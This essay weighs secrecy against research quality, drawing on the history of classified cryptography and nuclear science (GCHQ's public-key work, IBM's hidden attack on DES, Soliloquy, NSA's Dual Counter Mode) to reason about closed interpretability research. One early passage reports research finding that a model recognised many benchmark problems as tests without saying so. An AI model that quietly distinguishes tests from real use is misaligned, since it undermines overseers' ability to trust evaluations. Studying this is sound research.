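# Secrecy and research quality: what cryptography and classified weapons science suggest for interpretability

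## Closed research and how its quality can be judged

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Engineers design the training process, but they don't write the abilities that the network gains from it, so a company can build and sell a model without knowing how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse-engineering of a network into three steps: break it into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

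Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. One of their questions was whether the model, when writing a rhyming couplet, chooses a rhyme in advance or looks for one only at the end of the line. They split the model's internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. The researchers then suppressed both features and boosted one for "green", which changed the model's likely last word only when they did it at the line break. This showed that the model had picked candidate rhymes in advance. However, they found planning features in only about half of the poems, and their tools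 gave satisfying insight on roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Publish, share or withhold

A laboratory that learns something like this can publish it, share it with a limited circle, or keep it internal. Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) and released code with it. The paper introduced a method that trains a copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. The method indicated that Claude recognised 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, as tests, but almost never said so. Anthropic also warned that the descriptions can be wrong, and that those about a model's reasoning are hard to check. If another laboratory made the same finding about its own model and told nobody, only its own staff could catch a mistake.

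Sharing research with a limited circle falls between secrecy and publication. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of exchanges with an Anthropic researcher in May and June 2026 about a draft report on a small set of internal representations that a model can put into words. They objected that the draft had no evidence that concepts enter this set in an all-or-nothing way, as their theory of human consciousness predicts, and analyses of that point were then added. Anthropic made the work public in July, in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Computer security has a routine for similar limited sharing, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes after allowing time for a repair (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025, *The Pitfalls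 of "Security by Obscurity"*).

Closed research is research whose results only approved people may see, under law or company policy. Open research is research that anyone may check, use or attack. One of laboratories' arguments for closing interpretability research is that it could lead to capability spillover, the use of a safety or interpretability finding to make AI systems more powerful. The harms of closure are harder to judge. The longest record of closed research comes from governments, which have kept much of nuclear weapons science and cryptology closed for decades. Cryptology comprises cryptography (the design of ciphers) and cryptanalysis (the search for ways to break them).

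That record is relevant to error correction, which means finding and fixing mistakes in research, whether by its authors or by others. It is also relevant to talent flow, the movement of able people and their knowledge into, out of and between research groups. Mistakes in interpretability matter more as its findings come into use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including ways to detect misaligned reasoning that a model never puts into words.

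### How a government closes a field

In the United States, an official who classifies information must first judge the harm its release would do. *Removing Knowledge*, by the historian of science Peter Galison (2004), describes three levels. Information is Confidential if its release would cause "damage", Secret if it would cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it would cause "exceptionally grave damage". In 2001, 4,132 officials had the power to make that judgement, and they used it 260,678 times. A document that draws on classified sources takes the highest classification among them, and this derivative classification accounted for another 32.8 million actions that year, or 99% of the total.

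The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 make nuclear weapons information secret from the moment somebody writes it down, even if the writer has no clearance. No official has to decide to classify it, and the secrecy has no expiry date.

The IT Law Wiki gives the general conditions of access to classified information as proven eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information. A clearance alone is therefore not enough, because the need-to-know condition, or compartmentalisation, limits each cleared person to what the job requires. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010) automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value after 25 years, whether or not anyone has reviewed them, subject to exemptions. The order also set up a centre to work through a backlog of older records, which the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information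 Policy and Executive Order 13526* puts at more than 400 million pages.

Nobody knows how much science lies behind these rules. Galison estimated in 2004 that the classified world was five to ten times larger than the open literature that reaches libraries. He based this mainly on growth. Some 33 million classification actions in 2001, at roughly 10 pages each, produced 330 million new pages, while Harvard's libraries added about 60 million. He also compared the four million people who held clearances with the 500,000 college professors. Comparing total holdings gives a much smaller ratio. Galison's rough figure of 8 billion classified pages since 1978, which falls to 4 billion if yearly output grew steadily from zero, is about the same as the 7.5 billion pages in the Library of Congress. The classified pages include troop movements as well as physics, and many of the people with clearances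 do no research. So the estimate is decent evidence, now a quarter of a century old, that the closed world is very large, but it doesn't show how much of that world is science.

Cryptographers have an older rule about what should be secret. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form of the second: a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of key, and designers should assume that everything else, including the algorithm, is public. Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". This is because users can change a leaked key quickly, whereas a leaked design compromises every machine that relies on its secrecy. In public-key cryptography, even the key used to encrypt can be public, and only the key used to decrypt stays secret.

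Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer should assume that attackers know how the system works. The principle doesn't require publishing the design, so an agency can follow it in secret. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a sound design may add some protection, since an attacker must first work out how the system operates, but they object to relying on secrecy because it creates a false sense of security. Designers need review to find out whether a secret design would survive exposure, and secrecy limits the number of available reviewers.

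### Why more readers find more errors

Programmers say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If n reviewers work independently and each has probability p of spotting a given flaw, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.05, ten reviewers have a 40% chance of finding the flaw, and a hundred have a 99.4% chance.

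| Kind of flaw | 10 reviewers | 100 reviewers | 1,000 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer has a 5% chance | 40% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| Each reviewer has a 0.5% chance | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| Half of flaws invisible to everyone, 10% chance for the rest | 33% | 50% | 50% |

The top row supports openness less than it seems to, because a laboratory with a hundred independent reviewers on staff would catch nearly every flaw of that kind and outsiders would add almost nothing. Closure does the most harm when flaws are subtle, since a hundred insiders would find 39% of them and a thousand readers would find 99.3%. Publication does not guarantee a thousand readers, though, and if only three people read a paper carefully, n is three. Hall and colleagues repeat the security researcher Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people actually study it and developers promptly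 fix what they find.

In the bottom row, reviewers share an assumption that keeps them all from looking for half of the flaws. A single reviewer still has a 5% chance, on average, of finding a given flaw, but adding more reviewers can't raise the total found above 50%.

Interpretability may offer an example of an error that lasted for years although the evidence was public. In 2019 Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image-recognition network in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. The circuit became standard evidence for superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Much of the field stopped studying neurons directly and trained second models to separate the concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misreading. He had seen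 only one such circuit, and to his knowledge nobody has published another. The evidence had been public for about six years. Cammarata calls his new account a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), its companion study, comes from his own company, Goodfire, and he is one of its authors, so it is hardly an independent check.

Compartmentalisation harms research in a different way, by reducing the number of people who can see a flaw. The nuclear classification officer Arvin Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, describes a scientist who may not fully discuss results with a colleague of equal clearance in the same organisation, because the colleague works in another group and has no need to know. Suppose a flaw is visible only to someone who sees two parts of a project together, and that 5 of 100 cleared staff see both. If each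 person who can see the flaw has a 5% chance of finding it (p = 0.05), the chance that at least one does is 23%, compared with 99.4% if all 100 could see it. Separation could help if two teams worked on the same problem, since teams that never talk cannot pass an assumption to each other, but need-to-know rules normally give each team a different piece.

### What degraded quality would look like

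The most direct measure is how long it takes somebody to find an error. Open research provides a baseline, though the time varies widely. The work that Dehaene and Naccache saw in draft relied on a technique called the Jacobian lens, which averages measurements over many positions in a text. By October 2026, three months after publication, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had reported in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions corrupts the average. They released a corrected version, which also included an improvement from a post on the public forum LessWrong. If Cammarata is right, the misreading of the circuit lasted about six years, also in open research. A single error that survived for five years in closed research is therefore weak evidence against secrecy. A pattern of such errors, each spotted by outsiders soon after release, would be much stronger evidence.

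Discoveries left unused are a second kind of loss, which falls mostly on people outside closed research. Galison mentions radio astronomers who learned that American intelligence agencies had long understood important facts about the astronomers' own best instruments. The agencies lost nothing by this, so the loss would not appear in their own accounts.

Duplicated work counts as a drawback of secrecy only if researchers would have skipped it had they been able to read the existing answer. Quist lists needless duplication among the drawbacks of classification, but he also records that three groups in three countries independently measured the number of neutrons released in uranium fission within a few weeks of one another in the spring of 1939. Researchers who work openly also repeat each other's work when they race for the same result, and the repetition confirms results.

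Scientists who never apply because of secrecy leave almost no record, since they don't appear in personnel files. American officials have complained about losing recruits since at least 1949, but their complaints don't establish how many were lost. Quist's accounting also includes the benefits of classification. It is partly meant to delay an adversary, and a government may reasonably accept slower science at home if its rival loses more time.

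### Selection bias and the missing comparison

All of these measures depend on records, but the public sees records of only some secret work, through declassification, a leak or exposure. These records are not a fair sample, so judgments based on them are subject to selection bias. Declassification is also slow, and Galison cites a 1995 estimate that the Department of Energy had 280 million pages of classified documents, enough to occupy its reviewers for 9,000 years.

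The bias can make secret research look better than it was. Suppose two fields make 100 errors each. Researchers in the open field find 90 and publish them all. Researchers in the closed field find 60, and the government later releases the files on a third of those. A historian would count 90 errors in the open field and 20 in the closed one, and might well conclude that the closed field was more careful.

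Secret research can also look worse than it is, because auditors, courts and legislators investigate failures, while a secret programme that works can stay secret. Galison's examples of secrecy "gone amok" include the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft, an unworkable project that cost about $2.7 billion. He does not compare it with open aircraft projects that failed or secret ones that succeeded, so the example cannot show that secrecy raised the risk of failure.

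Releasing every file would remove the selection bias but not the main difficulty, which is that nobody can observe the same field over the same years without secrecy. Comparing a field before and after it opens is a poor substitute, because governments do not choose at random which fields to open. Both Galison and Quist point to microwave electronics and computing, where the American lead is said to have grown after a 1946 decision to release wartime research. But Galison credits pressure from industry for most of the declassification of the 1990s, and if something similar happened in 1946, the fields that opened were the ones about to flourish anyway. Closed fields also differ from open ones in that they often have wartime budgets and urgent deadlines, either of which can produce blunders or breakthroughs regardless of secrecy.

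The closest substitute is a problem that a secret group and an open group solved independently. The two groups at least worked on the same question, and the dates show which group answered it first and how long each took to use the answer.

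## Discoveries made both in secret and in the open

Public-key cryptography is the best-documented case of this kind. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out its main methods in the early 1970s, and the agency kept them secret until 1997. American academics found the same methods independently and published them in 1976 and 1977.

### GCHQ's route to public-key cryptography

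Until then, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, which somebody had to deliver. In the late 1960s, British military planners expected that every soldier would soon carry a radio, but they saw no affordable way to supply all the soldiers with keys. In 1969 they asked James Ellis to look for a solution, as Singh recounts in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999). Ellis worked for CESG, the part of GCHQ that protected British communications.

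In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis traces his idea to a Bell Telephone report from 1944. In the scheme it described, the receiver of a phone call would add noise to the line while the other person spoke, then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the two speakers had never shared a secret. Ellis saw that this worked because the receiver took part in the encryption, and he asked whether written messages could be protected the same way.

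Ellis's proof that secure non-secret encryption is possible uses three enormous lookup tables, which anyone may own, including the eavesdropper. The receiver picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x. The sender looks up x and the message p in the second table and sends back the result, z. The receiver then looks up z and k in the third table and finds p. The eavesdropper sees x and z but not k. If the entries in the first table are random enough, the only way to get from x back to k is to search the table. If k is 100 bits long, the table has 2^100 entries, which is too many to search but also too many to write down. The summary of Ellis's 1970 report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, therefore claims only that a solution exists in theory.

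For more than three years, nobody at GCHQ found a formula that could replace the tables. In September 1973, the agency hired Clifford Cocks, who had just given up a doctorate in number theory. About six weeks later, his mentor described the problem to him, and Cocks solved it that evening, in half an hour by his own account. Malcolm Williamson, a school friend who had also joined GCHQ, was sure there must be a mistake, but after looking for one for five hours he found another method instead. Williamson's *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974) describes a version in which the message passes between sender and receiver three times.

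He later simplified it into what is now called Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Both sides know a base x and a modulus q, which an eavesdropper may also know. One side picks a secret number a and sends x^a mod q, the remainder when x^a is divided by q. The other picks b and sends x^b mod q. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number, again mod q. Both get x^(ab) mod q, which they can use as a key. With x = 2, q = 11, a = 3 and b = 4, the two sides send 8 and 5, and both get 4. An eavesdropper would have to work out a or b, and no known method does that quickly on an ordinary computer when the numbers are large and well chosen.

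| Idea | GCHQ | Open research |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| Practical scheme based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman (RSA), April 1977 |
| Key exchange | Williamson, 1974, written up in August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |
| Digital signatures | None known | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
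| Knapsack encryption | None | Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 |

Dated memos support the first two GCHQ entries. The 1974 date for key exchange rests on recollection, because the memo from that January describes only the three-pass method. Williamson's *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976) is the earliest written account of the simpler method, and it came three months before Diffie and Hellman published theirs. Few people dispute GCHQ's claim as a whole, and *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that Whitfield Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the invention in parallel.

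GCHQ almost published the story in 1984. Richard Walton, a colleague of Ellis, told Singh that the agency wanted to win the confidence of customers outside the military and the diplomatic service, but dropped the plan during the uproar over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired intelligence officer. GCHQ published the story in December 1997, when Cocks was about to present a new result at a public conference. In its introduction, which Gutmann quoted in *UK spooks invent RSA* (1997), CESG called this the right opportunity "to set the record straight". The case is a good example of selection bias because the agency chose to release a success at a time that suited it.

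### Cocks's scheme in small numbers

Cocks set out his scheme in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973), which is about a page long. The receiver picks two primes, say P = 5 and Q = 7, keeps them secret, and publishes their product, N = 35. P must not divide Q − 1, and Q must not divide P − 1. Both conditions hold here, since 5 does not divide 6 and 7 does not divide 4.

To send the message M = 2, the sender raises it to the power N and keeps the remainder after dividing by N:

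C = 2^35 mod 35 = 18

The receiver works out two private numbers, P′ and Q′. P × P′ must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by Q − 1. Since 5 × 5 = 25 leaves 1 when divided by 6, P′ = 5. Q × Q′ must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by P − 1. Since 7 × 3 = 21 leaves 1 when divided by 4, Q′ = 3. The receiver then calculates:

18^5 mod 7 = 2

18^3 mod 5 = 2

The only number from 0 to 34 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by both 7 and 5 is 2, which is the message.

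This works because of a theorem by Fermat. If Q is prime and does not divide M, then M^(Q−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by Q. Since C is M^(PQ), the receiver's first calculation gives M^(P × P′ × Q). P × P′ equals 1 plus some multiple of Q − 1, and by the theorem that multiple only contributes a factor of 1. This leaves M^Q, which equals M modulo Q by the same theorem. (If Q does divide M, the result and M are both 0 modulo Q.) The second calculation works the same way with P and Q swapped.

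An eavesdropper can break this example by factoring 35. Cocks estimated that factoring N would take about N^(1/4) steps, or 10^25 for a 100-digit N, whereas the work of encrypting grows only as a small power of the number of digits. In RSA the receiver chooses the encryption exponent, while in Cocks's scheme it is always N. Ellis called the differences superficial but noted that a well-chosen exponent makes encryption simpler.

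### What GCHQ missed

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the public key. Cocks's scheme could have provided one. To sign a document represented by the number 18, the receiver in the example would decrypt 18 as if it were a message, get 2, and publish 2 as the signature. Anyone could check that 2^35 mod 35 is 18, but with large primes only someone who knew P and Q could have found 2 from 18. Neither Cocks's memo nor Williamson's two memos mention this use. The idea appears in Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper, *New Directions in Cryptography*, which the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits with introducing it.

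GCHQ also failed to foresee how widely people would use public-key cryptography. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says he had no idea where the technology would go. Ellis adds that nobody in the closed community anticipated knapsack schemes, which hide a message by making an attacker work out which numbers on a list add up to a given total. Missing them did little harm, because the schemes turned out to be weak.

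The cost of computing may explain why GCHQ didn't build Cocks's scheme in 1973, but it can't explain why nobody there wrote down the idea of a signature. Diffie and Hellman had no better computers. Cocks recalls that GCHQ considered his scheme seriously and decided, correctly in his view, that it was too expensive. It would have needed special hardware and would still have been slow, and the purpose had been to save money. But in 1976 Williamson estimated that a minicomputer could produce 1,600 bits of shared key in about five minutes, enough for 28 keys of the length the American government adopted the next year. He thought special hardware could easily do better, and that the method "could be implemented with current technology".

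Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, blames military needs. In an army, keys travel down the chain of command and units already trust their superiors. Businesses deal with strangers, and a signature is most useful when strangers may later disagree about who promised what. GCHQ took up the problem at the military's request, which fits this explanation. Schneier goes too far when he argues that the British did not see their invention as a solution to the problem of managing keys, which was the problem Ellis set out to solve. But on signatures, his explanation is more convincing than one based on the cost of computing.

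Secrecy made the gap harder to fill, because people outside government who needed signatures could not read Ellis's report and point out what it made possible. Secrecy may also have slowed the search for a practical scheme. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's formula, while RSA appeared within a year of Diffie and Hellman's first paper on the subject. This is only one comparison, and luck played a large part in it, since the first number theorist known to have tackled the problem at GCHQ solved it in an evening. Still, the open researchers had an advantage, because any number theorist in the world could read about the problem.

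People inside GCHQ could read everything that outsiders published, but they didn't always keep up with it. Williamson wrote in 1976 that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he had no proof that his method was secure. He knew that published work on computational complexity was relevant, and regretted that he lacked the background to understand it. Cocks learned about RSA from an issue of *Scientific American* he happened to read at lunch. Later, as GCHQ's chief mathematician, he pushed for closer ties with universities and set up an institute in Bristol where academics spend half their time on problems from the agency.

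The agency also lost out by keeping the work secret. Williamson wanted to go public in 1976 to block Diffie and Hellman's patent application, but his managers overruled him. Twenty years later, the company that sold RSA products was bought for $200 million. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982 and asked how he had invented public-key cryptography, Ellis answered that "you people did much more with it than we did".

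### The attack that IBM kept secret

By contrast, the IBM researchers who knew of differential cryptanalysis in secret put this method of breaking ciphers to use at once, in designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Researchers working in the open took another 16 years to find it. The American government adopted DES in 1977 to protect such things as bank transactions, and published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, gave those reasons in 1994 in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He explains that IBM knew of the attack by 1974 and kept quiet after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, because publishing the reasons would have revealed the attack and reduced the United States' lead over other countries.

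DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key, in 16 rounds. Each round combines half of the 64-bit block with some of the key bits using XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The result then passes through eight S-boxes, which are tables that replace six bits with four.

An attacker who doesn't know the key cannot follow one message through these rounds, but can follow the difference between two messages. Suppose the messages are 1010 and 0110, which have an XOR difference of 1100. If the key bits are 0111, XORing them with each message gives 1101 and 0001. The difference is still 1100, because the key cancels out.

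The S-boxes do change the difference, but unevenly. In one of them, 32 possible pairs of inputs differ by 110100, and 8 of those pairs give outputs that differ by 0010. An even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give two. An attacker can link such likely changes from round to round to predict how the difference will develop. The attacker then gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages with the right starting difference, and for each pair lists the values of the last round's key bits that are consistent with the prediction. The list always includes the true value if the pair followed the prediction and is more or less random otherwise, so after enough pairs the true value will have appeared most often.

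The cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir presented this attack at a conference in 1990. Their paper, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1991), reports that a personal computer broke a six-round version of DES in under 0.3 seconds and an eight-round version in under two minutes, but that the attack on the full 16 rounds was slightly slower than trying every key. Biham and Shamir later improved the attack so that it needed about 1.6 × 10^14 chosen messages, far fewer than the 7.2 × 10^16 possible keys. Coppersmith objects that this comparison is misleading, because attackers can try keys on their own machines but would have to persuade the target to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of text the attackers chose.

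DES withstood the attack because IBM had designed it to. One of the team's rules was that for any input difference in an S-box, no output difference could occur for more than 8 of the 32 pairs, so the attacker's prediction holds at each S-box with a probability of at most 1/4. Other rules spread each difference to more S-boxes in the next round. They were meant to make a difference affect at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average, or about 26 over 16 rounds. If the S-boxes behave independently, the whole prediction then holds at most once in 4^26 pairs, or about 4.5 × 10^15.

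Open designers had to work without these rules. The Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, which its designers described as better than DES in several respects. Bert den Boer broke the first version, which had four rounds, in 1988 with between 100 and 10,000 chosen messages. NTT responded with an eight-round version. Other researchers proposed strengthening DES by giving every round an independent key. Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of this kind in two minutes, as fast as they broke ordinary eight-round DES and with the same data. Increasing the key from 56 to 384 bits did not help because the key cancels out in their attack.

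The hardening of DES probably also delayed the public discovery of differential cryptanalysis, because researchers were studying the one major cipher whose designers had deliberately strengthened it against the technique. They had worked on DES in public since 1977, and by 1990 they had found no shortcut that did better than halve the key search. Coppersmith finds some of the ideas behind differential cryptanalysis in den Boer's work on FEAL, a cipher that nobody had hardened against it.

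The secret discovery did benefit the users of DES, whose cipher resisted a powerful attack long before anybody published it. The NSA may also have used the attack on foreign ciphers in the meantime, although no public record shows whether it did. But because the design was unexplained, many people suspected that it hid a trap door, and IBM could not refute them without revealing the attack.

### Soliloquy

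A later GCHQ case shows what outsiders can do with a secret result once they have it. The Register's *GCHQ boffins quantum-busted its OWN crypto primitive* reports that CESG, part of GCHQ, designed a cipher called Soliloquy in 2007 to resist the quantum computers that may one day break RSA. Between 2010 and 2013, three CESG researchers, Peter Campbell, Michael Groves and Dan Shepherd, developed a quantum attack on it. CESG abandoned the cipher, and in October 2014 it published an account of the work.

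Soliloquy uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The private key is a short element g of a certain number system, and the public key describes the grid of all multiples of g without revealing g. Many other elements generate the same grid, but nearly all of them are much longer. An attacker can therefore find any generator of the grid, then shorten it to g. *Recovering short generators via negative moments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2024) treats these two steps as separate problems.

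The first step was known to be slow on ordinary computers, but CESG believed it was fast on a quantum computer. The second step was surprisingly easy. Any two generators of the grid differ by a factor called a unit, and taking logarithms turns the search for the right unit into a search for the nearest point on another grid, which is normally very hard in high dimensions. But Soliloquy uses a number system from a family called cyclotomic, for which mathematicians can write down a convenient description of this second grid. Because g is short, the nearest point is very close, and simple rounding finds it.

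Outsiders had built the same weakness into their own designs. In *Soliloquy*, a mailing-list discussion that Bernstein opened in February 2015, he said he saw no relevant difference between GCHQ's cipher and an encryption scheme that Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren had published in 2010. Chris Peikert, another cryptographer, added that the attack also broke a 2013 construction by Garg, Gentry and Halevi, though not the great majority of lattice ciphers. Peikert admitted that nearly every expert, himself included, had missed the importance of a short generator for years. Several had considered the technique but given it up because they were trying to solve a more general problem, on which it fails.

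So GCHQ was developing the attack in the same years that open researchers published two vulnerable designs. Progress was quick once CESG published, even though its paper left out most of the details. Bernstein had at first dismissed the crucial claim as silly. By February 2015 Peikert and three colleagues had confirmed, with some help from CESG's researchers, that the shortening step worked. In March, *A fast algorithm for finding a short generator of a principal ideal* (2015) used the idea to attack both open designs without a quantum computer, though the attack is still slow. *Principal ideal problem and ideal shortest vector over rational primes* (2026) summarises what followed. Biasse and Song found a fast quantum algorithm for the first step, and Cramer, Ducas, Peikert and Regev found an algorithm for the second. Cramer, Ducas and Wesolowski then extended the approach to lattices that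 have no short generator, where it finds only moderately short points.

Outsiders also found a mistake in CESG's paper, which claimed that the quantum attack runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In April 2015 Jean-François Biasse wrote in Bernstein's discussion that he had met the researchers and that they could not support the claim. Nobody inside or outside CESG had analysed a central part of their quantum method. The researchers had also misread the introduction of a 2014 paper by other scientists, believing that the paper proved what they needed, and realised this only when they went through it with Biasse. In a comment on a blog post by Schneier (2014), Biasse added that the researchers agreed to correct the claim but later told him that their supervisors would not allow it, because the agency wanted to look more knowledgeable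 than academics.

This is only Biasse's account, and he was working on the same problem and had an interest in the credit. He also reports that the CESG researchers denied that the misreading influenced their decision to abandon Soliloquy. But if he is right about the facts, an outsider found an error within about six months that had passed CESG's own checks. Despite the error, CESG was right to drop the cipher, because Biasse and Song's algorithm later supplied the missing step by a different route.

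### The NSA's lead

It is harder to establish how far ahead secret research was in general, and the two best-known assessments are personal opinions. One comes from an unnamed NSA cryptographer who attended Eurocrypt, a leading academic conference, in 1992 and reviewed it for an internal newsletter. Aaronson quotes the review at length in *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers?* The reviewer found "almost nothing at Eurocrypt to interest us" and called this good news. The reviewer thought that academics did excellent work on questions remote from the agency's own, and that the conference had produced no new ciphers and no new ways of attacking old ones.

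The report shows that one reviewer at the NSA felt no competition, two years after Biham and Shamir had made the agency's old secret public. This is weaker evidence that the agency was ahead of the field, because a field can be irrelevant to an agency without being behind it. Aaronson warns that the report was the griping of one opinionated person, and that the theorists the reviewer mocked had introduced ideas in the 1980s that transformed cryptography and have since earned three Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science.

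In a comment under the post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak points to a passage on MD5, a widely used function that produces short fingerprints of files. Barak would have expected the NSA to be far ahead in this area, but the reviewer showed no sign of knowing about the attacks that academics found a few years later. This suggests that the NSA may not have been far ahead, but compartmentalisation could also explain it, since colleagues may have known about such attacks without telling the reviewer.

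The other assessment came from Brian Snow, a former technical director at the NSA, who joined a panel of academic cryptographers in 2010 (Waters, *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA*, 2010). Speaking for himself, Snow put the NSA ahead by "a small handful of years, on average". He credited its budget, its staff and its practice of reading what academics publish while publishing nothing in return. Shamir said he had looked through hundreds of titles of declassified articles from the NSA's technical journals and found no significant research on public-key cryptography. He asked whether this showed that the agency had been far behind. Snow replied that people who invent things in parallel don't always use the same terms.

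Snow's reply had some merit, because GCHQ called public-key cryptography "non-secret encryption", and someone scanning titles for the usual terms could easily have missed it. Shamir also saw only what the NSA had chosen to declassify. But Snow gave no example of a discovery under another name. Schneier had noted in 1998 that the NSA sometimes claimed to have invented public-key cryptography first, but that nobody outside the agency could tell whether it had. The first military device to use public-key cryptography, a secure telephone, dates from the 1980s, well after the academic papers.

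The dated cases don't show whether secret researchers' lead over open ones shrank. In order of secret discovery, the lead was about six years for the idea of public-key cryptography, three and a half for RSA and 16 for differential cryptanalysis. For the attack on Soliloquy, decades later, it was four years at most, and the agency itself ended it by publishing. Outsiders have also found flaws in some of the NSA's designs, which suggests that it was not ahead in everything. The dated cases are few, involve three different organisations and are biased towards short leads, because a lead can be measured only after it ends, when an outsider makes the same discovery or an agency releases its files. Any secret from the 1990s that nobody has yet rediscovered is missing from the list, although its lead would be longer than any of these.

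Some leads may never end this way. Diffie told the same panel that academics cannot study a whole range of problems that arise only from intercepting real communications, because interception is illegal for them.

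## Errors in secretly designed and openly designed ciphers

When a secretly designed cipher becomes public, outsiders can look for flaws that its own reviewers missed. The internal review was probably poor if they find a serious flaw within days, and probably good if capable people search for years and find nothing. The NSA has published several of its own designs, with very different results.

### Dual Counter Mode

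AES, the current American standard block cipher, encrypts 128 bits at a time. Longer messages need a mode of operation, a procedure for applying the cipher to successive blocks. In the summer of 2001 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards, was collecting proposals for modes to use with AES. Mike Boyle and Chris Salter of the NSA submitted Dual Counter Mode. The NSA wanted a fast mode that would both encrypt a message and reveal tampering, and that anyone could use without a licence.

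Barreto (2001), in *NSA's new mode of operation broken in less than 24 hours*, wrote on 2 August that the mode had taken 18 months to develop and that outsiders had already broken it. He gives no source for the 18 months. The 24 hours in the title are also uncertain, because the manuscript is dated 4 July and may have been public for weeks. But the written attacks came quickly. The messages from Wagner, Barreto and Shea (2001) include a 4 August analysis by Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, and the summary of a paper by Pompiliu Donescu, Virgil Gligor and David Wagner, dated 5 August. The NSA withdrew the mode on 9 August.

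The mode XORs each block of the message with a mask, encrypts the result, and XORs the output with the same mask. It makes the first mask by adding a secret number to a nonce (a public number that changes with every message) and doubling the sum. Each later mask is double the one before.

As a result, neighbouring nonces give related masks. Suppose numbers have four bits instead of 128 and the secret number is 0100. The first mask is then 1000 with nonce 0 and 1010 with nonce 1. An attacker gets the sender to encrypt 0000 under nonce 0 and then 0010 under nonce 1. The block cipher receives 1000 both times, so it gives the same output. The two encrypted blocks therefore differ only by 0010, the difference between the masks. A secure mode would make the second encrypted block look random, but here the attacker can predict it from the first without the key. The attack works whenever the secret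 number is even.

Rogaway also recovered the secret number, at least in the one case in 16 that he worked through for simplicity. He arranged for the cipher to process the same value in two different messages. XORing the two results cancelled the cipher's output and left the secret number XORed with a copy of itself shifted two places to the left. The shifted copy ends in two zeros, so the last two bits of the secret number are exposed. Those bits reveal the two before them, and so on. Anyone who knows the secret number knows every mask and can forge messages. Rogaway's note has a 2 where its formulas need a 4, but the attack works with that correction.

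Dual Counter Mode was nearly identical to IAPM, which a researcher at IBM had already published. Rogaway found two differences, and one of them, a simpler way of making the masks, made Dual Counter Mode insecure. He thought the NSA's remarks about IAPM showed that the agency did not understand it. Donescu, Gligor and Wagner concluded that Dual Counter Mode was not worth repairing.

If Barreto is right about the 18 months, the NSA's reviewers had far longer than the outsiders and still missed a flaw that an expert could explain in a few lines. But the outsiders were unusually well prepared, because the subject was young and academics had done most of the public work on it. Rogaway, Gligor and Donescu had also designed rival modes, which gave them a motive to look for flaws. A back door that strangers notice within days would be of little use, which counts against the possibility Barreto raised,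 that the NSA had acted in bad faith. The withdrawal was in the name of Brian Snow, who later said, in 2010, that the NSA was a few years ahead of academics. Even if he was right on average, the NSA was not ahead on this subject.

### The Clipper chip and Skipjack

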